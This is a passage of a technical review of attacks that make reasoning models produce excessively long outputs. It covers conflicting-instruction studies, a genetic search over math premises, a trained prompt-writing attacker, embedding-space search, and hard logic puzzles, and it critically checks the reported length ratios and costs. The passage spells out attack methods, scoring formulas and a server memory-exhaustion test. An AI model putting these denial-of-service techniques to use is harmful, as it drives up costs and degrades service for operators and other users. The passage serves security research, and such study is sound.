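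Of the seven models without special training in reasoning, six never gave that answer and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. These models usually followed the chain and answered "True". The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5 and 72.5 percent. Most of the 16 models had scored at or near 100 percent on chains of 128 rules with no contradiction.

The contrast is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. "True" was the correct answer in every test without a contradiction, so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score on those tests and zero on the tests with contradictions. The prompt also didn't tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply that F is true. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may therefore reflect how models interpret the answer options as well as whether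 they detect contradictions.

The position of the contradiction mattered, but its effect varied by model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the expected answer in 90 percent of trials when the contradiction came last and in 55 percent when it came first. Two of the three larger reasoning models did better when the contradiction came first.

One result, from Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning-plus, looks like saturation. The model exceeded its context window in all 20 trials with the contradiction at the end. The researchers excluded those trials from its score, along with 13 of the 20 with the contradiction at the start. The prompt contained only a handful of short rules, so the model's reasoning probably filled most of the window.

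But the model ran on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory and a window of only 8,192 tokens for the prompt and the trace together. It also produced only three valid trials out of 20 on the 128-rule chains, which contained no contradiction but took up more of the window. On a 24 GB card with a 32,768-token window, the same model finished all 40 contradiction trials within an output limit of 8,192 tokens, so the contradiction evidently did not make it reason endlessly. The two runs used different serving software, which may also have affected the outcome. Islam and colleagues report no trace lengths, so their results cannot show whether the contradiction made any model reason for longer.

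### Conflicting instructions

Researchers have mostly studied which of several contradictory instructions a model follows. For *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write 1,080 tasks with up to five incompatible instructions each, and reviewed what the agents wrote. In one task, the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a saved note each specify a different capitalization style for the same field names. The researchers tested 14 open models and used a program to check which instruction each of almost 1.9 million replies followed.

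The order and placement of conflicting instructions had a large effect on which one the models followed. When both were in the same message, 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, 23 to 63 percent did. When an operator's policy at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction most of the time, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed the policy 63 and 76 percent of the time. Replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions rarely mentioned a conflict or hedged (at most 2.9 percent, by a keyword count).

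If conflicting instructions exhausted a model's reasoning, adding more conflicts should make it lose track of its instructions. Laddha and colleagues tested something close to this by raising the number of conflicts from one to three while keeping the prompt at eight instructions and the same length. They measured how often a reply followed any of the competing instructions. The share fell by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen 3, 1.0 for Qwen 3.5 and 8.8 for gpt-oss, but all three confidence intervals include zero. The test used only ten sets of instructions, so a moderate effect remains possible. For gpt-oss, the interval runs from a fall of 18.3 points to a rise of 0.6.

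Reasoning often helped when the prompt stated the priorities explicitly. When each instruction had a number and lower numbers took priority, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed the rule in 75.7 percent of decided replies without reasoning and 95.4 percent with it. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money could therefore get more wrong choices.

The study's closest measure of reasoning length is its count of unfinished replies. With reasoning on, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model left 9.0 percent of its replies to conflicting instructions unfinished, compared with 1.3 percent with reasoning off. The conflict may not be the cause, because a small model's replies may sometimes run too long anyway, and the published counts give no matching share for instructions without a conflict. Laddha and colleagues stored the reasoning text but did not analyse it. They also sent every instruction on its own as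 a control, so their records could show whether a conflict lengthens the reasoning.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a user's conflicting request. As the number of exchanges grew, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally followed the system instruction less often. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English and the user then asked for French. Gemma followed the system prompt in 61.7 percent of cases with one exchange in between and in none with eight. Yet when a separate prompt asked whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, Gemma answered almost perfectly at every distance.

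Kariyappa and Suh read the reasoning traces to find where each failure began. They sorted failures into three types: the model left out or misstated the relevant instruction in its trace, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reasoned correctly but disobeyed in its final response. On tasks about style and format, most of the Qwen model's failures were ranking errors when the two instructions were close together. As the distance grew, the model increasingly left out or misstated the earlier instruction. Leaving it out is almost the opposite of exhaustion, because a model cannot reason at length about a conflict if its trace never mentions one of the instructions. The main results include no trace lengths. Like the study by Laddha and colleagues, this one shows that models make wrong choices, but it does not show that conflicts exhaust them.

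Repairing those choices does take computation. Kariyappa and Suh had models check their own drafts and rewrite any that broke a higher-ranking instruction. This reduced failures on the style and format tasks by 81 to 99 percent, but the check raised the median delay by 48 percent even for requests without a conflict. Requests with a conflict also need a rewrite. With this safeguard, conflicting instructions may therefore require more computation even if they don't lengthen the original trace.

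### Vendor advice and ambiguous requests

Advice for developers makes a stronger claim about reasoning length than the experiments do. An unofficial summary of OpenAI's guidance, jc-aiwiki's *openai gpt 5 prompting guide*, warns that GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile conflicting instructions. Its example is a medical-office prompt that forbids scheduling without the patient's consent but also tells the model to assign a same-day appointment without contacting the patient. *Prompting tips for coding with GPT-5*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, warns about vague or conflicting directions and recommends a more specific prompt or a lower reasoning effort if the model "overthinks" simple problems. The claim is plausible, but neither page gives token counts.

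The experiments above did not measure reasoning length for ambiguous requests either. Like a contradiction, an ambiguous request allows more than one candidate answer. But a model may settle on one reading without considering the other, and then the ambiguity adds no reasoning. The trace should grow only when the model identifies both readings and keeps trying to decide which one the user meant. Researchers could measure this by giving the same model intact, ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete versions of each question.

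## Can the worst inputs be found automatically?

In the experiments described so far, researchers made faulty questions by hand or with simple rules. An attacker can instead use a program that generates inputs, measures how long a model reasons about each one, and refines the most promising. Three groups have built such systems, and all three made models write far more than usual. The size of the increase is less certain because it depends heavily on the normal questions used for comparison.

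### A genetic search through math problems

*Inducing Overthink* describes a genetic algorithm that works much like the search for sponge examples but rearranges statements instead of characters. A language model first splits each math problem *x* into a list of premises *P* and a question *q*:

x = (P, q), where P = [p₁, p₂, …, pₙ]

The search begins with ten intact problems. In each of five generations, it keeps the highest-scoring versions and picks the other parents at random, favoring those with higher scores. Two parents have an 80 percent chance of swapping either their questions or one premise each. Their offspring then have a 20 percent chance of losing a premise or gaining one from another problem.

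These operations soon produce the kinds of fault that Fan and colleagues introduced deliberately. In one published example, they added a sentence about selling pastries to a problem about roses in a vase, then changed the question to one about pencils and crayons. But the search does not require a fault, and one of four other results printed in the paper still looks like a complete problem with an answer.

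To score a version, the program counts the tokens in the reasoning trace, *L*, and the hesitation words, *H*, such as "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". It combines the two counts as follows:

score = α × (L − mean of L) / (standard deviation of L) + (1 − α) × (H − mean of H) / (standard deviation of H)

The means and standard deviations are those of the current generation, so each term measures how far a version is above that generation's average. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the traces in one generation average 2,000 tokens and 20 hesitation words, with standard deviations of 1,000 and 10. If α is 0.7, a trace of 4,000 tokens with 25 hesitation words scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55. A trace of 3,500 tokens with 50 hesitation words ranks higher despite being shorter, because it scores 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.95.

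The researchers added hesitation words because a search for length alone may find responses that are merely wordy. Their tests support the idea, but not consistently. On the MATH competition problems, responses averaged 18,315 tokens with an α of 0.7 and 6,258 with length alone. On GSM8K, however, an α of 0.5 led to only 567 tokens, compared with 1,535 for length alone. In a separate test on MATH, length alone reached 15,611 tokens, the best list of hesitation words 22,070 and a list of random words 13,701. The hesitation words probably help, but the two MATH results for length alone differ so much that the size of the benefit is unclear.

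Scoring one version takes one query, so a search that starts with ten versions and adds ten in each of five generations takes about 60 queries. Even if every response ran to 9,000 tokens, the search would cost about $11 at $20 per million output tokens. Longer searches find stronger inputs, with diminishing returns. In one test with ten versions per generation, the average response grew from 5,249 tokens after five generations to 8,896 after thirty.

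### Results by model

The search raised the average length for all four models on all three sets of problems. These are the length ratios, calculated from the published averages for searched and intact problems:

| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 8.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 14.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

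Models with similar ratios can use very different numbers of tokens. On MATH, o3 averaged 1,618 tokens for the searched inputs, while Qwen3-Thinking averaged 13,007. The method also worked outside mathematics, with ratios of 5.9 for programming tasks, 3.9 for science questions and 3.2 for open-ended conversation.

Inputs found by search led to between 1.3 and 5.4 times as many tokens as questions with a missing premise, and the factor was below 2.5 in ten of the twelve comparisons. Even these comparisons favour the search, because its averages come from the last generation, after several rounds of selection for length, while nobody had selected the missing-premise questions for length. Response length also varies between runs, so a search that measures each input once will keep some inputs that only happened to get a long response on that run.

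### The 26.1-fold increase

The paper's headline result is that responses become up to 26.1 times longer. This is the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's longest response to a MATH input found by search (12,206 tokens) to its longest response to an intact one (467 tokens). The ratio of the average lengths is similar, at 24.8. The paper also contrasts 26.1 with a gain of 3.2 for missing-premise questions, but the same calculation on the same set of results gives 14.5 for those questions.

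The denominator is the larger problem. In these results, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 355 tokens on intact MATH problems, while Fan and colleagues measured 3,200 for the same model. Both studies used the same pool of problems, so the difference must come from which problems they chose, how they ran the model or how they counted tokens.

An easy sample could explain some of the gap. Fan and colleagues' average covers 58 problems, whereas each search started from ten that the program picked at random. But DeepSeek-R1's longest response was 467 tokens, so every problem in the sample would have had to be easy for it. In the same table, Qwen3-Thinking averaged 3,618 tokens on intact MATH problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2,889. If all the models received the same ten problems, which the paper does not specify, the sample was not easy.

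A difference in how tokens were counted fits the GSM8K results better. DeepSeek-R1 averaged similar lengths on missing-premise questions, with 3,093 tokens in *Inducing Overthink* and 3,246 in the study by Fan and colleagues. On intact questions, it averaged 343 and 1,226 respectively. This pattern would appear if *Inducing Overthink* left out the reasoning trace only for intact questions, since leaving it out everywhere would have lowered both of its averages. Fan and colleagues counted the trace and the answer together. *Inducing Overthink* refers only to "output token length", so an inconsistent count is plausible but not established.

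The ratio changes greatly with the baseline. In the paper's own transfer test, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,259 tokens on intact MATH problems. Dividing the same hostile average of 8,817 tokens by each of the three baselines gives:

| Source of the normal length | Normal length | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 355 | 24.8 |
| Transfer test | 1,259 | 7.0 |
| Fan and colleagues | 3,200 | 2.8 |

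The last two rows combine measurements from different experiments, so they show how sensitive the ratio is but do not correct it. An appendix gives a better estimate, based on ten runs of the search on each set with new starting problems. The averages give ratios of 10.8 for both SVAMP and GSM8K and 8.1 for MATH, on a model that the paper does not name. Dividing longest by longest, as the headline does, gives only 3.0 for MATH. One standard deviation appears twice in the MATH results, which may be a copying error. Still, the searched inputs drew longer responses than both intact and missing-premise questions in all 30 runs, so the effect is not in doubt.

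### From a small model to larger ones

An attacker can also run the search on a cheap model and send the results to an expensive one. The researchers tried this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the resulting inputs raised average output length on the four larger models by factors of 1.7 to 9.3. The highest factor, for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH, is calculated from the paper's printed averages (11,697 and 1,259 tokens), although the paper lists it as 7.1.

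*Inducing Overthink* describes the transferred inputs as weaker than those found on the target itself, but they drew more tokens in five of the twelve comparisons. On MATH, for example, they drew 3,406 tokens from o3, compared with 1,618 for the direct search. The experiments used different samples, so the results do not show that transfer is the better method, only that a search using 60 queries to the target has no dependable advantage over one that never queries it.

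Transferred inputs are not always worth the effort of searching, either. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 generated an average of 2,845 tokens for them, slightly fewer than the 3,093 for missing-premise questions, which require no search.

### Training a model to write the attacks

Liu and colleagues went further and trained a model that writes new hostile prompts on request. They argue that a practical attack must draw a long response from a short prompt (amplification), resemble normal traffic in both its prompts and the responses (inconspicuousness), and be efficient to optimise. They show that the statistical difference between hostile and normal traffic is the sum of a part for the prompts and a part for the responses, so a fluent prompt does little to hide the attack if the response is an obvious loop.

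The third requirement is that the search itself be fast. If an attacker tests each prompt by waiting for the full response, the search slows down as the prompts get stronger. On a server with eight A100 graphics processors, seven progressively stronger prompts took between 23 and 191 seconds each. Liu and colleagues avoid the wait by estimating trace lengths with their small network, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds per prompt.

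They call all three requirements necessary, but the genetic search succeeded even though it waited for every response. Sixty responses at 191 seconds each take a little over three hours, even when run one at a time. Slow feedback mainly hinders methods that need thousands of trials, such as reinforcement learning.

The attacker model started out as Qwen3-8B. The researchers had it write puzzles, used OpenAI's o1 to shorten those that were too long, and collected 100 examples for each of three limits: 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The examples included nested logic puzzles, contradictory constraints and tasks with many steps to verify. After training a separate copy on the examples for each limit, the researchers improved each copy by reinforcement learning. In every round, the model wrote eight prompts and received a reward for each:

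reward = predicted length + w × dissimilarity

The first term is a rescaled logarithm of the estimated trace length. The second, with weight *w*, is higher when a prompt differs from the other seven. Without this term, the model wrote nearly the same prompt every time. A prompt over the limit received no reward, and a separate penalty kept the model close to its original way of writing, so the prompts stayed readable.

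The correlation of 0.75 between estimated and real lengths comes from prompts in the network's training data. On new prompts for the same model, the correlation was 0.56. The network also picked which of two new prompts ran longer 71 percent of the time, which was evidently accurate enough for training.

### What the trained attacker achieved

The version limited to 256 tokens performed best, with an average of 18,759 tokens across ten models. The table compares it with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition:

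| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The claim of "6–7×" more tokens than benign queries matches the ratio obtained by averaging SimpleQA and SimpleBench, a set of common-sense puzzles that drew 4,268 tokens, as the baseline. The ratio is 16.2 against SimpleQA alone, 4.4 against SimpleBench and 1.6 against AIME. Which ratio applies depends on the service. A company whose customers ask for opening hours should expect a ratio close to 16.2, while a mathematics tutor should expect one closer to 1.6.

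Without any training, an attacker who copied AIME problems would draw almost two thirds as many tokens as the trained attacker. Qwen3-8B without the extra training wrote prompts that drew 12,201 tokens, and the closest rival, a conventional language model, wrote prompts that drew 13,904. Reinforcement learning therefore increased the token count by roughly a third to a half over what an ordinary model could achieve. On GPT-5, the decoy tasks of Kumar and colleagues required 1,355 tokens of input but drew 11,301 tokens, more than the trained attacker's prompts did.

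The often-quoted amplification ratio of 286.7 comes from the version limited to 128 tokens. Its prompts averaged 60 tokens and drew responses averaging 17,096 tokens. It sent a third as much text as the 256-token version and did slightly less damage per request.

The choice of normal traffic also affects the server simulation by Liu and colleagues. If a share *p* of requests is hostile and each takes *r* times as long as a normal one, the hostile share of computing time is

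share = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With *p* at 0.1, the reported share of 64.3 percent implies that *r* is about 16. This is the ratio expected from the token counts, since all the normal requests in the simulation came from SimpleQA. If normal traffic had resembled SimpleBench, with a ratio of 4.4, the share would have been about 33 percent. The simulated server also handled one request at a time, whereas commercial services usually process many together.

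### Searching with numbers instead of sentences

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, search for hostile prompts without starting from meaningful text. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 values, too many to adjust by trial and error. The researchers therefore search over a list *z* of only 20 numbers and expand it with a fixed random table *A*:

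E = Az

The program divides *E* into 20 embeddings and replaces each with the nearest real token in an open model's vocabulary. It sends the resulting text to the target and records the response's length. A standard optimisation method then draws new values of *E* close to those that led to the longest responses, and the program repeats the process. The attacker needs no access to the target's internals.

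The researchers estimate that a search costs about 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents on an OpenAI model. On four of the eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10,000 output tokens were enough to find a prompt whose response reached the test limit of 4,096 tokens. The other four needed up to 100,000.

But 4,096 tokens is a short response for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,200 on ordinary competition problems in the tests by Fan and colleagues, and 18,136 on AIME. The results on commercial services therefore do not show whether the prompts would produce extremely long responses under a higher limit. The attack also worked on Llama 3.2, which is not a reasoning model, so some of the long responses may be failures to stop writing rather than long attempts to solve a problem.

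*ThinkTrap* prompts also transfer poorly. The researchers optimised a set of prompts on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, then tested them on other models. Most responses from other Llama models and from unrelated models stayed below 800 tokens, while responses from models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 outputs often passed 4,096. This suggests that the weakness comes from the training examples rather than the architecture, which fits the finding of Fan and colleagues that a model can learn to overthink through distillation.

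### A server that ran out of memory

Li and colleagues also tested their prompts on their own server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They sent 100 hostile prompts at ten per minute, which an ordinary rate limit would permit.

Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. With ten prompts arriving per minute, about 40 requests were in progress before the first ones finished, and each held its own key-value cache in memory. Memory use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 gigabytes to 8. After the 80th prompt the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. The server remained partly responsive but was very slow.

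The test shows clearly that long responses can exhaust memory without a flood of requests, but it is less informative about commercial services because the server was so weak. Even with every response limited to 256 tokens, the server slowed down significantly. Many ordinary answers are at least that long, so ten normal requests per minute might have overloaded it too. In tests on a larger private system with Ascend processors, the attack reduced throughput to as little as 1 percent and raised delays up to a hundredfold.

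### Cost, readability and feedback

The three methods make different demands on an attacker:

| | Genetic search | Trained attacker | Search over embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 60 responses | Training an 8-billion-parameter model and a length predictor | 10,000 to 100,000 output tokens |
| Readability | Normal sentences that may not fit together | Coherent puzzles | Little reason to expect fluent text |
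| Feedback while searching | Full responses from the target or a substitute | Estimates from an open model | Response lengths from the target |

Training an attacker model takes the most work up front. Liu and colleagues also had to collect full responses from an open model to train the length predictor, which moved the slow feedback to the start rather than eliminating it. Afterwards the model can write any number of different prompts with little extra work, which is useful if a service blocks known prompts or stores its answers to them. The searches that take less work make more sense for somebody who wants only a few effective prompts.

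Liu and colleagues describe *ThinkTrap* as stealthy, while *Inducing Overthink* describes *ThinkTrap*'s prompts as having limited readability. The second description seems more likely, because the search rewards only length, not grammar. The genetic search preserves whole sentences, but a reader would soon notice a question about pencils at the end of a story about roses. The trained attacker's puzzles are the least conspicuous, and the filters Liu and colleagues tried caught very few of them.

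A service can make feedback harder to obtain by hiding the reasoning trace, but this affects some methods more than others. The genetic search loses its count of hesitation words, and the paper does not explain how it scored o3, whose full trace OpenAI hides. The trace's length is harder to hide, because customers who pay by the token can read it from their usage records and anyone else can estimate it by timing the response. The trained attacker needs neither measurement from the target, because it learned from an open model before attacking.

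## Do these inputs still work on the models of 2026?

Older saturation attacks still work on some models of 2026, but their effect varies widely. *SMTrap* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) tested three of them on seven models. The prompts from *ReasoningBomb* drew an average of 69,644 tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2,491 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *SMTrap*'s own attack, which uses hard logic puzzles, drew long responses from all seven models, though it is debatable whether this shows a weakness or the puzzles simply require long reasoning.

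Most of the attacks described so far were developed on models from 2024 and 2025. When the technology site Hackaday covered such attacks in *Star Trek Was Right About Prompt Injection, Sorta*, a reader objected that the models tested were over a year old and that the researchers should at least have repeated the tests on current ones.

### Older attacks on newer models

The other two attacks that Yang and colleagues retested, AutoDoS and CatAttack, date from 2025. AutoDoS repeatedly changes a prompt and uses a model's responses to judge each version. Its prompts are long, at roughly 4,600 tokens if the published amplification ratio of 5.99 comes from the average lengths. CatAttack adds irrelevant sentences to a problem, and the same sentences can go with any problem. These are the average numbers of tokens that each model generated:

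| Model | CatAttack | ReasoningBomb | AutoDoS | Sudoku | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,067 | 5,739 | 35,854 | 59,191 | 124,522 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,291 | 2,491 | 9,734 | 28,942 | 31,029 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11,205 | 14,388 | 20,915 | 32,392 | 28,663 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21,186 | 69,644 | 35,418 | 109,300 | 91,677 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17,279 | 31,354 | 38,682 | 115,334 | 80,271 |
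| MiniMax M2.7 | 22,931 | 34,944 | 25,590 | 77,041 | 85,593 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17,784 | 26,315 | 28,825 | 75,354 | 92,776 |
| Average | 13,392 | 26,411 | 27,860 | 71,079 | 76,362 |

No attack is strongest on every model, even among the older three. AutoDoS made Claude Opus 4.7 generate six times as many tokens as ReasoningBomb did, but it made DeepSeek V4 Pro generate half as many.

The study includes no normal requests for comparison, so it gives no length ratios. This matters most for CatAttack. If Opus 4.7 writes about 1,000 tokens for the same problems without the irrelevant sentences, the attack did not lengthen its output. The 21,186 tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro are equally hard to interpret, because hard mathematics can take that many without an attack.

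The original ReasoningBomb results allow a rough comparison over time. Liu and colleagues drew about 6,800 tokens from GPT-5 and between 21,000 and 25,000 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the retest, the newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models all wrote less than the older ones, while the newer DeepSeek model wrote more than three times as much. Part of that rise may come from a higher output limit, and the two studies may also have used different prompts and reasoning settings. The prompts clearly lost much of their effect on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but nobody has shown that the companies fixed the problem.

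A second retest does include normal requests. Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, took 210 questions from seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general instructions, and applied several attacks to them. Two of the attacks were the genetic search from *Inducing Overthink* and a version of the decoy tasks of Kumar and colleagues. The study reports reasoning and visible output separately, which makes it possible to calculate a length ratio for the reasoning alone:

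| Model | Genetic search, all tokens | Genetic search, reasoning | Decoy tasks, all tokens | Decoy tasks, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

On the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the genetic search mostly lengthened the visible answer. DeepSeek's average answer grew from 306 to 11,840 tokens, while its reasoning grew by only 50%. The Qwen model's reasoning hardly changed in length. The searched inputs were three to eight times as long as the original questions, so the models may have had more to respond to. Longer answers and longer reasoning both raise the bill, but an operator can see a long answer, and a simple limit on answer length would prevent it.

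The ratio of 4.0 on DeepSeek V4 Pro is well below the 12.0 to 24.8 that *Inducing Overthink* reported for DeepSeek-R1, but much of the difference probably comes from the denominator. In the earlier study, DeepSeek-R1 answered normal questions in 355 tokens or fewer, whereas V4 Pro averaged 4,445 on the mixture used by Mou and colleagues.

Mou and colleagues also tested a new attack that gives the target model a role to play. A language model analyses each question and writes a suitable character whose habits include repeated checking, self-correction and delaying a conclusion. The length ratios ranged from 2.5 on GPT-5 nano to 7.6 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the Qwen model, the attack multiplied total tokens by 5.5 but reasoning tokens by only 1.5.

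On DeepSeek V4 Pro, too, these ratios depended heavily on the question. The roles multiplied output by 17.3 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and by 2.7 on competition problems from AIME 2025, even though the AIME responses were longer (37,546 tokens, compared with 23,679). For the elementary word problems of SVAMP, the paper gives a ratio of 8.2 when it divides the average hostile length by the average normal length, but 55.5 when it averages the ratios for each question. A few questions with very short normal answers can greatly raise the second figure. The paper's maximum of 207.6 comes from a single question that normally drew 106 tokens.

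### Trial and error in a logic puzzle

The puzzles of Yang and colleagues are valid Sudokus and zebra puzzles, each with exactly one solution. A zebra puzzle gives clues about the residents of a row of houses and asks who lives where. Responses to the puzzles still averaged 71,079 and 76,362 tokens, more than twice as many as the strongest older attack produced. At $20 per million output tokens, 76,362 tokens would cost about $1.53.

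Yang and colleagues attribute the length to the way models solve such puzzles. A model proposes a value, checks it against the rules, finds a contradiction, withdraws the value and tries another. It writes out each step, so every failed attempt lengthens the trace. In DeepSeek V4 Pro's traces, the researchers classed 85.2 percent of the text from 200 Sudoku puzzles and 96 percent of the text from 200 zebra puzzles as this kind of search.

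Those shares probably overstate the amount of trial and error. A program sorted each line into one of four categories by keyword, and words such as "therefore" and "because" put a line in the largest category, checking constraints. As a result, straightforward deduction also counts as search. The figures show that the traces were mostly about solving the puzzle, but they don't measure how much of that work led to dead ends.

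A better test of the explanation uses Z3, a conventional solver from Microsoft Research. Z3 also makes tentative choices and follows their consequences. In a Sudoku, for instance, it may put a 7 in one cell and then find that another cell has no possible number left. Such a contradiction is called a conflict, and the solver has to revise an earlier choice. A language model works quite differently but has to deal with the same contradictory combinations, so Yang and colleagues expected puzzles with more conflicts to produce longer traces.

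They sorted puzzles into 12 levels, from fewer than 100 conflicts up to about 1,200, and took 30 from each level. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each received every puzzle three times. The correlation between conflict level and output length, averaged over the three models, was 0.90 for Sudoku and 0.79 for zebra puzzles. Two other solver statistics, the numbers of tentative choices and automatic deductions, had correlations of only about 0.5.

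These high correlations need careful interpretation. They appear to be between each level and the average length at that level, and averaging over 30 puzzles removes much of the variation between individual puzzles. The number of clues also varied between puzzles, so the researchers describe conflicts as a useful predictor rather than a cause they had isolated. The correlations don't measure how much longer the traces become, because a small but steady increase can have a correlation close to 1.

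### How much the conflicts add

On GPT-5.5 the increase was moderate. Yang and colleagues compared puzzles with lower and higher conflict counts, with and without wording that told the model not to use tools:

| Puzzle | Lower conflict | Higher conflict | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,941 | 27,176 | 30% |
| Sudoku, tools discouraged | 21,380 | 28,942 | 35% |
| Zebra | 23,125 | 30,171 | 30% |
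| Zebra, tools discouraged | 22,096 | 31,029 | 40% |

The average conflict level rose from 12 to 24 for Sudoku and from 12 to 43 for zebra puzzles. If length grows as a power of the number of conflicts, the Sudoku results without the extra wording give an exponent of

*k* = log(27,176 / 20,941) / log(24 / 12) ≈ 0.38

For zebra puzzles, the same calculation gives about 0.21. Doubling the conflicts would then lengthen a Sudoku response by 30 percent and a zebra response by about 16 percent. Two points are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but they rule out near-proportional growth over this range.

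However, even the "lower conflict" puzzle is fairly hard. Level 12 apparently stands for about 1,200 conflicts, the top of the range in the correlation test. The comparison therefore shows that a fairly hard puzzle of this type already takes most of the reasoning that a higher-conflict one does, but not how little an easy one would take.

The same seven models also used many tokens on puzzles that people designed by hand. Yang and colleagues measured averages of 67,873 tokens on Sudoku-Bench and 54,000 on Pencil Puzzle Bench, both public collections. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 used more tokens on Sudoku-Bench than on either set of generated puzzles. An attacker could copy published puzzles instead of generating new ones and still get at least 70 percent of the effect.

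Yang and colleagues reply that a public collection is finite, so a provider can recognise its puzzles, store the answers or block them. Their program produces a fresh puzzle in 36 to 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, without querying any model. This helps an attacker keep going, but it makes each puzzle only slightly more demanding for the model. It also doesn't make the puzzles the worst possible inputs. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a maximum that somebody has proved or found by exhaustive measurement.

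The researchers also tried graph colouring, in which the solver must give connected points different colours. GPT-5.5 wrote 20,127 tokens for a low-conflict example and 35,712 for a high-conflict one. This suggests the effect extends beyond Sudoku and zebra puzzles, but one example of each kind is weak evidence.

### Minutes of reasoning on a website

Token counts from a programming interface do not show what a subscriber could do on a chatbot's website. Yang and colleagues therefore entered the prompts by hand on OpenAI's site, using the strongest thinking mode, and noted the reasoning time that the site displayed. They submitted each prompt three times. These are the averages in seconds:

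| Attack | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 15 | 53 |
| CatAttack | 26 | 55 |
| ReasoningBomb | 36 | 70 |
| Sudoku | 315 | 880 |
| Zebra puzzles | 184 | 1,308 |

The models spent about 3 to 22 minutes on the puzzles, while none of the older attacks took much more than one minute on average. GPT-5.5 was faster than GPT-5.4 in every case, possibly because it needed fewer tokens, ran on faster hardware or was under a lighter load that day.

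These sessions used the wording that discouraged tools. Without it, GPT-5.5 took 144 seconds for the Sudoku puzzles and 78 for the zebra puzzles, less than half as long. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's ability on the website to write and run a short program that finds the solution. Results from the programming interface support this explanation. The model had no such tool there, and the wording changed the length by only 3 to 6 percent on the same puzzles. An ordinary user would also send a prompt without the wording, so one to two and a half minutes is a better estimate of how long such puzzles normally take on the website.

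Gu and colleagues point out that whether a long session causes a denial of service also depends on the system's spare capacity, whether a limit cuts the work short, and whether other users share the same resources. Yang and colleagues did not send prompts in bulk or try to disrupt the site, so their tests show the resources one request uses but not its effect on other users.

More tokens also don't always mean a longer delay. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 124,522 tokens per zebra puzzle in under 14 minutes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 91,677 tokens and took more than 46 minutes. An attacker who wants to run up a bill might therefore choose a different target from one who wants to occupy a server.

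### Hard problems and impossible ones

A model that writes 70,000 tokens about a valid puzzle may be doing what its developers intended, since longer reasoning often improves results. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites DeepSeek's own figures for its V4.1-Flash model, which show that raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased output about 2.5 times and the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent. In *PotARCin* (2026), a study of abstract visual puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took up to an hour on one part of the evaluation. When the researchers switched off its reasoning for one set of puzzles, its accuracy fell from 37.6 to 21.8 percent.

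A Sudoku differs from an ill-posed question in when the model could reasonably stop. Each contradiction in a Sudoku rules out a possibility, so even failed attempts make progress, and a search that stops halfway is of little use to the user. When a question lacks a necessary fact, the model can give a complete and correct reply as soon as it notices the gap. Further reasoning can only add guesses, as DeepSeek-R1's did about the price of Kyle's book.

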